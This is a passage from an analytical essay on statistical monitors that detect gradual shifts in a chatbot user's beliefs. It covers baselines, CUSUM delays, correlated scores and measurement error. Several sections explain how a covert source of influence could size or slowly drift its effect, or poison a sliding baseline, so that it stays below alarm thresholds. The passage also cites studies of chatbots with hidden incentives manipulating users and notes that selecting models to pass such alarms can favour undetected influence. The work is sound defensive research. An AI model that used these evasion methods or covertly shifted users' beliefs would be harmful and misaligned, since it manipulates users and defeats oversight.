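A fixed baseline, such as the first 30 conversations, preserves the evidence of slow movement, but a monitor that uses one also flags every lasting change, including those that come with growing older or following the news. Suppose Marta's support for assisted dying rises by a quarter of a standard deviation after a friend's illness and stays there. A CUSUM designed to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, with γ = 1,000, would raise an alarm after about 95 conversations on average. Over several years, most people probably change their minds this much about something, and a monitor tracking dozens of beliefs would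 keep finding such changes.

A sliding baseline, the obvious remedy, can hide a slow drift because the monitor recomputes it from the most recent scores. If scores rise steadily by b per conversation, the average of the last w scores lags behind the current level by only b(w + 1)/2. With Marta's slope and a window of 30 conversations, each new score is on average 0.08 standard deviations above the baseline, whether in the first month of monitoring or the tenth year. This is less than a CUSUM's usual allowance of 0.25, so the sum tends to fall however far she moves.

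In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested control charts on simulated AI agents that learn from one another. With limits fixed early on, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents picked up new information. With limits recomputed from the last 200 steps, those alarms largely disappeared, but the chart also missed an agent that turned hostile slowly enough. They conjecture that every monitor faces this tradeoff. It would apply to monitoring people too, since scores alone don't distinguish learning from being led. Someone who knew how the monitor recomputed its limits could deliberately shift a person's views slowly enough to avoid an alarm.

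Machine-learning engineers often use detectors that automatically adjust the length of their window of recent scores. The best known is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. Its window lengthens while the scores look stable. After each new score, ADWIN splits the window at various points and compares the averages on either side. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older side.

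A window that can keep growing eventually catches slow drift. When it holds n of Marta's conversations, the averages of its two halves differ by bn/2, and the standard error of that difference is 2/√n. After a year, the difference is 0.30 standard deviations and the standard error is 0.18, which is weak evidence. If the detector requires a gap of four standard errors, it needs about 217 conversations, or nearly two years. It then discards the older scores, so the next comparison starts from a level that has already drifted. An operator who reads only the current window would see a series of modest adjustments but not the total drift. If the engineers cap the window at 60 conversations to save memory, the halves never differ by more than 0.15 standard deviations, and the detector misses the drift.

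One compromise is a sliding baseline that stays well behind the present. A 30-conversation window that ended 60 conversations ago lags Marta's current level by 0.38 standard deviations, which is enough for a CUSUM to accumulate. The window also fully absorbs a one-off change of opinion after about nine months, so the effect of the friend's illness would eventually stop registering as drift. Running this alongside a fixed baseline would show a reviewer both recent and total movement.

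In *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, Browne (2022) warns that methods which estimate the baseline while looking for a change can gradually lose the original baseline, because they adjust it to fit the first part of the transition. Browne models the drift itself, treating the process as either stable or changing at a steady rate at any moment, with separate change points for the start and end of each gradual change. A particle filter, which keeps many candidate histories and gives more weight to those that predicted the latest data well, estimates which state the process is in. On synthetic data and on brain recordings from an epileptic seizure, the model identified gradual changes faster and more accurately than models that allow only sudden changes.

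For belief drift, the separate end point would be useful, because a user whose beliefs shifted last spring and then settled needs a different response from one whose beliefs are still shifting. But the analyst has to specify a plausible range of slopes beforehand, and nobody has measured those slopes in chatbot users.

None of these designs helps if the user was already drifting while the monitor recorded the baseline, as Marta was. If a user's average rises by half a standard deviation over the first 30 conversations and then stops, a baseline from those conversations already includes half of the rise. That leaves a shift of only 0.25 standard deviations, which the monitor takes 83 conversations to flag, instead of 31 (at γ = 1,000). A questionnaire before first use would avoid the problem, and so might the person's older writing, if the analyst can score it on the same scale as the conversations.

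### Scores that depend on each other

People have moods and preoccupations that last longer than one conversation, so high scores tend to follow high scores, and the chatbot's replies add to this dependence. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model's interactions as one dependent process, in which each response and the user's reaction to it shape the next prompt. Xie proposes scoring each interaction, monitoring the scores for change and, after an alarm, suspending the old calibration until someone has rebuilt it. The article is a position piece without experiments and is about the behaviour of AI systems. Its point about dependence also applies to users, since what a user asks in March depends on what the chatbot told them in February.

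Ignoring the dependence between scores makes false alarms much more frequent. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM designed to detect a shift of half a standard deviation at γ = 1,000 would raise a false alarm in under 300 conversations on average if neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.2, and in well under 100 if the correlation is 0.5.

One common solution, which Han and Tsung describe, is to fit a time-series model to the scores and monitor the residuals, the differences between each score and the model's prediction. If the model is right, the residuals are roughly independent and the standard charts work again. But the model's predictions also adjust to the change, so the residuals show only part of it. With a correlation of 0.5, a lasting step appears at full size in the first residual and then at about 58% of its original size, measured in standard deviations of the residuals. By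 the first-order formulas, this triples the detection delay for a step. It lengthens the delay for a ramp by only 44%, because the drift keeps increasing.

The analyst also has to estimate the correlation, and an estimate from 30 baseline conversations has a standard error of nearly 0.2. A correlation large enough to badly distort the false-alarm rate could therefore easily be mistaken for zero. *Reaction times of monitoring schemes for ARMA time series* (2015) derives delays for correlated series of this kind and finds that tuning the scheme to shorten the delay also produces more false alarms.

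### Changes that don't matter

Some changes in a score stream have nothing to do with beliefs. Statisticians call these nuisance changes. For example, Marta might switch from typing to dictation and sound blunter, or the operator might update the language model that rates her conversations.

Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, take the example of a motor bearing. Its vibrations change when the motor goes from idle to active, which is harmless, and also when the bearing fails. The changes can come in either order, at unknown times, and a failed bearing vibrates differently in an idle motor and an active one. At every step, Lau and Tay calculate how likely the recent data would be if the bearing had failed, and divide this by how likely the data would be under the best-fitting explanation in which only the harmless change occurred. They raise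 an alarm when this ratio is high enough. In simulations, this worked better than detecting the harmless change first and then resetting the monitor, where any mistake at the first stage carries over to the second.

To use their method, an operator needs to know what each kind of change looks like in the data. The operator could learn how dictation alters scores by studying other users who switched to it. For an update to the rating model, having the new model rescore Marta's old conversations would be simpler. But the method can't distinguish the effect of a parliamentary debate from that of a persuasive chatbot if both would raise her score by the same amount and at the same pace.

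### Tests that assume less about the scores

The standard charts rely on roughly normal scores. An e-detector replaces that assumption with a series of bets. The monitor bets against the claim that Marta's average is still at its baseline of 0.10, and after each conversation it multiplies its stake by

1 + c(x − 0.10)

where x is the raw score and c sets the size of the bet. With c = 0.5, a score of 0.30 multiplies the stake by 1.10 and a score of −0.10 multiplies it by 0.90. If her average is still 0.10, the expected multiplier is exactly 1 whatever the shape of the distribution, so the bets make no money on average.

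Since the change could start at any time, the monitor opens a new bet of 1 at every conversation and adds up the current stakes. This is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure from the previous section, with the multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. While nothing changes, the total grows by 1 per conversation on average. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches γ, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least γ conversations. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) uses the same argument, with ordinary likelihood ratios, to set the threshold for a detector of changes in slope.

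How much this monitor slows detection depends on the size of the shift. Because scores can fall as low as −1, c has to stay below about 0.9 to keep the multiplier positive. For the model swap that raised Marta's average by 0.12, this cap makes the evidence grow about half as fast as in the ideal CUSUM. For a shift of 0.02, the best c is about 0.5, and the evidence grows almost as fast as in the ideal CUSUM. During slow drift, the shift stays this small for a long time, so this kind of monitor suits it well.

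The guarantee still requires the expected value of each score, given everything before it, to be no higher than the baseline. Correlated scores violate this requirement because a high score makes another high score likely. An error in the estimated baseline also violates it.

*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) removes the need for a known baseline. The method starts a new confidence interval with every observation, each valid at all later times, and raises an alarm when no value lies inside all of them. If each interval has an error probability of α, the mean time to false alarm is at least 1/α. But its guarantee on delay applies only if there are enough scores before the change to narrow the interval to less than the size of the shift. For the 0.12 model swap at γ = 1,000, narrowing it that far would take roughly 200 stable conversations, more than Marta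 has in a year.

Monitors of the average also miss some changes of mind altogether. If Marta stopped arguing the other side for the sake of it, her scores would vary less, but their average might not change. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) describes a monitor for changes anywhere in the distribution. It also takes longer to detect smaller changes.

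### A test on long dialogues

The closest practical test so far is *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, by Ali Şenol. It tracked the quality of language models' answers to arithmetic and bookkeeping questions, not people's beliefs. It is still relevant because it ran calibrated change detectors on streams of about 100 observations, roughly the length of Marta's year.

In the first experiment, Şenol gave three models 48 school mathematics problems piece by piece over four to nine turns. In one version the model's input included its earlier replies, and in the other it included only the user's messages. Including the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

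Şenol then replayed the finished sessions as a stream that switched from the second version to the first partway through, and ran the detectors on measures of reasoning quality. Şenol set the thresholds using 2,000 shuffled streams without a change, so that 5% of such streams would raise a false alarm at any point. The best configuration caught 6.7% of the changes, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

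In the second experiment, three models each went through 30 dialogues of 100 turns, in which they had to keep track of something like a budget or a warehouse inventory. When the models could see the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never got harder. Accuracy also fell in the dialogues meant to define normal behaviour, so most detector settings had no accuracy threshold that met the 5% target. On the other quality measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

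To remove the collapse, Şenol replaced the conversation given to the models with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy then followed the scheduled difficulty, which allowed a fair test of the detectors. A CUSUM on accuracy, with rules fixed after development on GPT-4o-mini, was tested on two new models. It caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule based on logical contradictions caught 11 and 16 of the 18, respectively, but it also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues in which nothing had changed.

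Part of this failure came from the monitor's design. It averaged scores over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the raw scores, with turns 1 to 30 as a fixed baseline. This version caught 14 of 18 drifting dialogues for Llama-3 70B, but it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 stable ones, five times the intended rate.

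The other cause was that the streams were too short. In simulations, the original monitor design had an 80% chance of detecting a drop within 33 turns of a single dialogue only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, from 80% to about 30%. The real drops were between 10 and 30 points. A 50-point drop is 1.25 standard deviations of a right-or-wrong score, twice Marta's movement over the whole year. At a similar false-alarm rate, even an ideal CUSUM would take about 40 turns on average to flag a 20-point drop, which is longer than the 33-turn deadline.

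The quality measures that needed no answer key had a different problem in that they tracked accuracy poorly. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its logical coherence slipped only from 0.54 to 0.47. The model had settled on a wrong account of the budget or inventory and was reasoning consistently from it. More data would not have fixed a monitor that relied on these measures dropping. A belief monitor could fail the same way if it scored something easier to measure than the belief itself, such as how calm or consistent Marta sounds.

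Combining dialogues helped with the shortage of data. In the simulations, averaging six dialogues at each turn reduced the smallest detectable drop to 20 points, and averaging 18 reduced it to 10. On the real dialogues with correct summaries, a CUSUM on groups of six detected the change in all three drift schedules for both new models. However, each model had only two stable groups to test for false alarms, and one of those four groups produced a false alarm.

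## When the source of influence knows the monitor

The delays in the previous two sections assume that nobody chose the size of the shift with the monitor in mind. A covert adversary is a source of influence that knows the monitor's false-alarm setting and sizes its effect to stay undetected. It might be a company that wants to sway its users without alerting an outside auditor. No monitor is guaranteed to catch such an adversary, but a good one can keep the hidden influence small. If Marta's monitor has a fixed baseline and γ = 1,000, a constant shift has to stay below about a fifth of a standard deviation to go undetected for a year on average. An operator who keeps updating the baseline loses this protection. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs and from simulated power grids, vehicles and water tanks, and nobody appears to have tested such an adversary on people's beliefs.

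### Why a small enough shift stays hidden

A shift of µ standard deviations adds µ²/2 to the evidence with each score. The monitor takes γ scores to raise a false alarm even without a shift, and over that many scores the shift adds γµ²/2. If µ = 1/√γ, the total is only 0.5, which multiplies the odds of a change by about 1.6. For γ = 1,000, that shift is 0.032 standard deviations.

Ramtin and colleagues, whose formulas for the continuous model gave the earlier table of delays, prove that the delay depends on whether the adversary's shift shrinks more slowly or faster than 1/√γ as γ grows. If it shrinks more slowly, the delay is roughly 2 log(γµ²)/µ², which becomes a negligible fraction of γ. If the shift equals 1/√γ, the delay is about 0.56γ. If it shrinks faster, the delay approaches γ. For a shift of fixed size, the delay grows only with log γ.

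When the shift is 1/√γ, an alarm carries almost no information, because alarms are only 1.8 times as frequent as with no shift. If 10% of users have shifted by this amount and the monitor restarts after each alarm, about 16% of alarms will concern a user who has shifted. If the same 10% had shifted by half a standard deviation, the share would be about 78% at γ = 1,000.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the result to scores that arrive at discrete times, where no exact formulas exist. It proves that the amount by which the statistic overshoots the alarm threshold approaches zero as the shift shrinks. The continuous-time formulas therefore become exact in the limit of small shifts, which are the ones that matter for gradual drift.

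The 2026 paper also covers an adversary who changes the spread of the scores instead of their average. Extra variance of order 1/√γ stays hidden in the same way. If a chatbot made Marta's opinions slightly more erratic without moving them in either direction, even a monitor designed to detect that change would take about as long to flag it as to raise a false alarm.

### A ceiling on the total effect

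Ramtin and colleagues measure what an adversary achieves before the alarm by multiplying the shift by the detection delay, and they call the result damage. For example, a shift of half a standard deviation that goes undetected for 30 conversations does 15 units of damage. The table uses their continuous formulas.

| Shift | Delay, γ = 1,000 | Damage | Delay, γ = 10,000 | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
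| 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 15 | 49 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 83 | 21 | 153 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 24 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 552 | 18 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 819 | 8 | 5,630 | 56 |

Medium-sized shifts do the most total damage, because the monitor catches large shifts quickly and tiny shifts have little effect. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the worst shift is of order 1/√γ and does damage of order √γ. Solving their formulas numerically puts the worst shift at about 3.3/√γ, the detection delay at 0.23γ and the damage at 0.77√γ.

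Because the worst-case damage grows with the square root of γ, accepting four times as many false alarms halves it. At Marta's 120 conversations a year, γ = 1,000 means about one false alarm every eight years, with damage of at most 24 units. With γ = 250, there is a false alarm about every two years and the maximum falls to 12. A large service that raises γ to reduce its reviewers' workload therefore allows a covert adversary to do more damage.

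The ceiling applies to the average user. Detection times vary widely when the shift is this small, and roughly one user in ten would go more than twice the average time before an alarm.

The result also depends on how harm grows with the size of the shift. Multiplying shift by delay assumes that 100 conversations at a tenth of a standard deviation do as much harm as 10 conversations at a full one. The 2026 paper allows other rules. If small shifts do almost as much harm as large ones, the worst-case damage grows nearly in proportion to γ. If harm grows with the square of the shift, the formulas give a worst case of order log γ, and the adversary gains nothing by being subtle. The squared rule seems more accurate for one person's opinions, since moving Marta by a thirtieth of a standard deviation probably changes nothing she does. But a tiny shift across a whole electorate could decide a close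 vote, which is one reason to pool users as well as monitor them individually.

### How far a hidden adversary could move one person

Measuring damage in these units suits a power grid, where false data does harm for as long as it flows. For a belief, a more natural measure is how far the person has moved. With a fixed baseline, that distance is the shift itself, so the adversary faces a direct limit on it.

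At γ = 1,000, an ideal monitor takes an average of 120 conversations to detect a constant shift of about 0.19 standard deviations, which for Marta is 0.04 on the scale from −1 to +1. At γ = 10,000, the shift that takes this long to detect rises to 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.06 on her scale. An adversary could hold her at that shift for a year, but moving her by 0.12, as in the model-swap example, would trigger an alarm within weeks.

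A growing shift can get further than a constant one before it is detected, because most of the evidence arrives late. At Marta's rate of drift, the best chart in the earlier comparison raised its alarm when she had moved about 0.4 standard deviations. Ramtin and colleagues assume a constant shift and independent scores, so their ceiling doesn't cover this case.

They also assume a monitor designed for the exact shift the adversary chose, which no real operator could know. For a CUSUM designed for a shift of half a standard deviation, the worst-case damage at γ = 1,000 is about 33 units, compared with 24 for the ideal monitor. At γ = 10,000, it is about 185, compared with 77. With the fixed design, damage grows almost in proportion to γ rather than to its square root, so making false alarms rarer allows far more damage than the theorem suggests.

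Errors in the baseline matter just as much, because the standard error of Marta's 30-conversation baseline is about the same size as the largest constant shift that can go undetected for a year.

### When the baseline follows the user

The limit on distance disappears if the operator uses a sliding baseline, which absorbs the influence as it goes.

Suppose the monitor's baseline is the average of Marta's last 30 scores. If she moves steadily and her current level stays 0.1 standard deviations from that average, she is moving about 0.77 standard deviations a year. After five years, she would have moved almost four standard deviations but would still be only 0.1 from the baseline.

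An attacker who can influence a detector's training data can teach it to treat later attacks as normal. Security researchers call this poisoning, and the gradual version "boiling the frog". *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies it in intrusion detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag departures from it. The paper evaluates several poisoning methods against a detector based on principal component analysis, which summarises the main patterns in the traffic, and develops a defence.

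Defences against poisoning often rely on most of the training data being clean. For example, an analyst might replace an average with a median to limit the effect of a few extreme values. The median would do little for Marta, because in a slow drift every recent score has moved by a similar amount, so the median moves with the average.

Retraining doesn't always make a detector ineffective. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems were more robust to this kind of poisoning, even though they learned continuously from new data. This result may not carry over to beliefs. The readings in a plant are physically related, so a falsified water level has to agree with the readings from the pumps and valves. A person's opinion on assisted dying has far fewer fixed relationships with anything else an operator could measure.

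An operator can also poison a fixed baseline by resetting it. If a reviewer dismisses an alarm as an ordinary change of mind and resets the baseline to Marta's current level, the adversary can start again from there. Ten shifts of 0.2 standard deviations, each dismissed this way, would add up to two standard deviations. It is safer to restart the running sum but keep the original baseline on file, so that the next reviewer can see the total movement.

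### Lessons from attacks on control systems

Engineers who protect power grids and factories were studying attackers who know how the detector works before people began to worry about chatbots. The attacker falsifies sensor readings so that the controller makes bad decisions, and the detector compares the readings with a physical model.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, changed how engineers judge such detectors. A detection rate for known attacks means little if the attacker can design one that raises no alarm, so the paper instead measures the worst impact an undetected attack could have and relates it to the time between false alarms. Urbina and colleagues found that many published detectors did not limit that impact. Designers of a belief monitor should likewise report how far a user's beliefs could move before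 an alarm, as well as how quickly the monitor catches the shifts it was designed to detect.

Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, analyse two ways of defeating a CUSUM. The first is an intermittent attack. The sum falls whenever the readings return to normal, so an attacker can avoid detection by pausing before the sum reaches the threshold. If the attack shifts the mean of normally distributed scores, it must be active less than half the time to keep the sum from building up on average. Kurt and colleagues note that such attacks are especially effective against systems with strict limits on false alarms, because those systems have high thresholds.

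Intermittent influence is less of a threat to a belief monitor than to a sensor monitor. Sensor readings return to normal when an attacker stops falsifying them, but a lasting change in Marta's opinion would still show in her scores during the weeks without influence. If her opinion returned to normal whenever the influence paused, she would not have drifted in the sense used here. Short bursts of influence could still do harm, for instance in the week before a referendum, but a monitor tuned for slow drift would be the wrong tool for detecting them.

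The second attack is small and continuous. It stays below the size that the detector's designers assumed, so the sum never tends to climb. The allowance of 0.25 creates this blind spot in Marta's monitor, and a monitor that tracks beliefs has it too.

To close both gaps, Kurt and colleagues ran three detectors at once and raised an alarm when any of them did. The first was a CUSUM that estimates the attack as it goes. The second tested each time step alone, to catch short bursts. The third checked whether the distribution of the last 80 time steps matched normal operation, without assuming anything about the attack.

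They tested the combination on a simulated power network with 23 meters. It took 39 time steps on average to detect one attack with small false readings, compared with 48 for the CUSUM alone at a similar false-alarm rate. It was slightly slower than the CUSUM alone against larger attacks, because the extra detectors added false alarms and they had to raise the CUSUM's threshold to compensate. In a separate comparison at equal false-alarm rates, the single-step test was most often the first to detect an intermittent attack, and the 80-step test was most often the first to detect a small continuous one.

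A sliding window is dangerous mostly when it is used as the baseline. The 80-step test used recent data but kept its baseline fixed, and a belief monitor can do the same by comparing Marta's last 80 scores with her original baseline.

### Which defences survive an informed adversary

Comparing a user's views with a fixed baseline helps most against a source that knows the monitor, because the source can avoid detection only by limiting how far it moves those views from the baseline in total. This comparison still flags honest changes of mind and misses any influence that predates the baseline.

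**Several time scales.** Running several CUSUMs, each designed for a different size of shift, narrows the blind spot. At γ = 10,000, the CUSUM designed for a shift of half a standard deviation allowed up to 185 units of damage. Adding a second designed for a tenth of a standard deviation, and raising both thresholds to keep the total number of false alarms roughly the same, lowers the maximum to about 140 or less. At γ = 1,000, the higher thresholds cancel most of the gain. This defence therefore helps most when an operator insists on very few false alarms, which is also when a covert adversary could otherwise exploit the blind spot.

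*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) adds a check for attacks that keep every reading within its normal range but push consistently in one direction. The detector adds 1 to a count for each reading above a reference point and subtracts 1 for each reading below, regardless of how far the reading is from that point. The count never goes under zero. It resets when it reaches a set level, and the detector tracks how often these resets happen.

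Suppose the reference point is Marta's usual median and the level is 3. With no change, a reset comes every 12 conversations on average. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation puts 54% of her scores above the median, and resets then come every 10 conversations on average. That difference would take a long time to establish. For normally distributed scores, counting signs discards information that a well-designed CUSUM would use. But counting signs doesn't depend on the exact shape of the score distribution, and Bonczek and Bezzo recommend running it alongside a CUSUM. They tested the pair in simulations of an unmanned ground vehicle.

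A chatbot helps produce the data that the monitor uses, an advantage that most attackers of power grids lack. It influences which subjects come up and how Marta phrases her answers. If the monitor scores her only when assisted dying comes up, the chatbot can leave it with few scores by avoiding the subject, however much her opinion has changed.

Control engineers have tried switching randomly between sensors so that an attacker can't tell which readings count. The equivalent here would be short questionnaires, sent at random times by someone other than the chatbot's provider, with questions drawn from a large pool. They would measure Marta's opinion without the chatbot's involvement, but they could not stop the chatbot from influencing her between questionnaires.

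The main drawback is slower detection. With one questionnaire a month and one false alarm every eight years, an ideal monitor would take about a year to detect the 0.12 shift from the model swap, compared with ten weeks using her conversations. If questionnaire answers were half as noisy as conversation scores, the delay would fall to about five months. Varied wording slows detection by adding noise. If it raised the standard deviation of her conversation scores from 0.20 to 0.25, detection would take 33 conversations instead of 23.

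**Randomised thresholds.** An adversary that doesn't know the detection threshold has to guess how large an attack will go undetected. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) models the choice of threshold as a game. In each period, the defender draws one of six settings at random, with mean times between false alarms ranging from 10 steps to a million. The attacker knows the settings and their odds but not which one was drawn. The defender is penalised for false alarms and for the damage done, and the attacker gains nothing if the detector catches the attack.

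They solved the game for a simulated system of four water tanks. In one version, with a single type of attacker, the defender's best strategy was:

| Mean time between false alarms | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 33% |

The attacker's best reply was to be cautious, and 96% of the time it sized the attack to pass undetected at a setting of 100 or 1,000. Compared with a permanent setting of 100, the attacker gained no more on average, and the defender had only about a third as many false alarms.

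This trade-off is attractive, but it depends on detection wiping out the attacker's gain. If the monitor catches a chatbot after six months, Marta's opinion has still moved. The threat of detection deters the attacker only if it carries a penalty, such as a fine or the withdrawal of the model, that outweighs what the attacker has already achieved. The attack in the game also ends before the defender draws a new threshold, whereas belief drift could continue through many draws. Umsonst and colleagues add that an attacker who watches the pattern of switching before acting could gain more.

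Random measurement and random thresholds only work if someone outside the provider runs them, because a company that sets the thresholds for its own chatbot already knows what they are.

### Influence with no intention to hide

Most of this theory assumes an opponent who knows γ and plans around it. The agreeable chatbot described earlier could shift its users' beliefs with no such plan.

In that case, there is no reason to expect the size of the shift to scale with 1/√γ. Making false alarms rarer doesn't make the chatbot subtler, so the ordinary detection delays apply. The shift may still be too small to detect, but only because the chatbot's influence is weak. The ceiling of 0.77√γ still holds under the same assumptions, since it covers every constant shift, whether or not anyone chose it.

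The adversarial model becomes relevant again once the monitor affects which systems are released. Suppose a provider trains 20 versions of a chatbot, discards those that trigger belief-drift alarms in testing, and releases the one users rate highest. If users tend to prefer versions that influence them more, this procedure favours the strongest influence that raises no alarm. The result resembles what a covert adversary would choose, even though nobody intended to hide anything and the chatbot needs no knowledge of γ. Penalising alarms during training would create the same pressure, probably more strongly.

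We don't know how strong this pressure would be in practice, because it depends on whether influence and user ratings are correlated and on how many versions a provider compares. As a simple precaution, the provider can keep at least one monitor out of both training and model selection and use it only to check the released version. This monitor would use different questions and a different scoring model. If it detects drift when the monitor used in selection detects none, the provider has evidence that selection has favoured influence that the selection monitor misses.

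## How accurately beliefs can be read from conversations

The delays calculated so far don't account for how closely Marta's scores follow her beliefs. The best available evidence on this comes from an experiment in which people rated a belief before and after talking to a chatbot. Language models that read the transcripts predicted the change with correlations of at most 0.46, even though they were also given each person's starting rating. A monitor whose scores were about that accurate would take roughly three to four times as long to detect a sudden shift. Survey questions measure belief more directly, but an operator can't ask them nearly as often, and repeated asking may change the belief.

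### Predicting belief change from a transcript

For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Jocelyn Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK to build a dataset named PUPPET. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more is generally beneficial even at high risk. They rated the statement again after a conversation of 5 to 10 turns with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the chatbot. Each version had a harmful hidden incentive (such as promoting a product), a prosocial one or none, and was either personalised or generic.

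The mean shift was 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of 22.4. Ignoring direction, ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but the median change was close to zero. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people produced changes of almost the same size. Everyone had a conversation between the two ratings, so we can't tell how much of the spread comes from people's ordinary inconsistency in placing a slider.

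Shen and colleagues then ran four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or persuasion on all the conversations and compared nine of their measures with the size of each person's belief change. The best measure, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The other eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Manipulative phrasing doesn't always change people's minds, and detectors can all miss phrasing that does.

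Detectors also perform poorly on the task they were designed for. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had AI assistants try to manipulate simulated users. A yes-or-no detector missed 73% of the manipulative assistants. Scoring manipulation from 0 to 10 and flagging scores above a low cutoff reduced the misses to 20%, although the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on their own data.

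Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript, and all four did better than the detectors. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. But the predictions were poor when measured in points. The average error was 14.3 points for GPT-4o, 15.6 for DeepSeek, 15.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16.6 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 15.7 for guessing that nobody had changed. A no-change guess is hard to beat on this measure when the median change is near zero. The models' squared error was between 4% and 20% lower than that of a constant guess.

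The models also knew each person's starting rating, which a passive monitor lacks. That rating predicts change without any reading at all, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise and plenty to fall. If ratings before and after the conversation have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, the starting rating has a correlation with the change of

−√((1 − ρ)/2)

With ρ = 0.7, that is −0.39, as strong as DeepSeek's result. The true ρ in PUPPET may differ, but much of the models' apparent skill could have come from the starting rating rather than the conversation.

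The models' average errors matter if an operator wants to estimate how far a whole group has moved. Llama overestimated the change by 2.8 points on average, so its estimate of the average shift would have been about 6 points instead of 3.3. Gemini overestimated it by 2.1 points and GPT-4o underestimated it by 1.3. Adding demographic and personality profiles made no consistent difference. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate for the personalised chatbot with a harmful incentive, where the correlation was 0.54. All four models did worst with the personalised prosocial chatbot, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt persuasion is easier to read, which is discouraging for anyone building a monitor to catch subtle influence.

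*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of knowing a person's starting stance. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their stances on three topics, read Reddit comments and rated their stances again. Six language models were then asked to imitate each person. When given the person's real starting stance, five of the six models showed no systematic bias in direction. When the models had to guess the starting stance from a personal profile, all six failed to reproduce the final stances and placed too many people near neutral.

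Pohl and colleagues gave the models none of the participants' own writing, so a monitor that reads Marta's words has more evidence than those models had. But when her words reveal little, a rater may show the same tendencies as the models. The models also changed their stance more often than the people did, and in smaller steps. A rater with this tendency could make one abrupt change of mind look like gradual drift.

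### What measurement error costs

A monitor needs to read the level of a belief in each conversation, which may be easier than reading a change. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 used what 9,977 baseball fans wrote about their day at the stadium to predict how they had rated it. Two-thirds of the predictions were within one point of the fan's own rating, and they tracked daily trends with a correlation of 0.92. But they were about a point too low on average, mostly in the middle and upper range of the scale.

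A monitor compares Marta with her own baseline, so a constant error of this kind would cancel out. But an error that appears only in the upper range would hide part of any rise into that range. The fans were also asked directly to describe their experience, whereas Marta may reveal her opinion only in passing.

Random error makes detection slower. As an illustration, suppose Marta's score has a correlation of 0.45 with her belief, close to the best result in PUPPET. A belief shift of one standard deviation then moves the score by only 0.45 standard deviations. The first-order detection delay is proportional to 1/µ², so it grows by a factor of 1/0.45², or about five. At practical false-alarm settings, the continuous formulas used earlier give a smaller increase:

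| Shift in belief | Perfect score, γ = 1,000 | Correlation 0.45, γ = 1,000 | Perfect score, γ = 10,000 | Correlation 0.45, γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 36 | 15 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 96 | 49 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 83 | 216 | 153 | 512 |

If the model swap moved Marta's actual belief by 0.6 standard deviations, a monitor with γ = 1,000 would need about 75 conversations to flag it instead of 23, or seven and a half months instead of ten weeks. The delay increases proportionally less for a ramp because the shift keeps growing. At Marta's slope, it would rise from 84 conversations to about 135, or a little over 13 months.

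PUPPET's correlation compares changes across many people, and nobody appears to have measured how closely scores follow one person's belief over months. The calculation also assumes that errors in different conversations are unrelated. If the rater always mistakes Marta's dry humour for hostility, the error is part of her baseline and won't be mistaken for drift. Errors that last for weeks and then fade are worse than random ones because they look like drift.

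### When words and beliefs differ

People often say less than they believe. If Marta voices only half of any change in her opinion, the 0.6 shift appears as 0.3 and takes about 65 conversations to detect, even with a perfect rater. She might also voice more of her existing support as she comes to trust the chatbot, and the monitor would record a rise although her belief had not changed.

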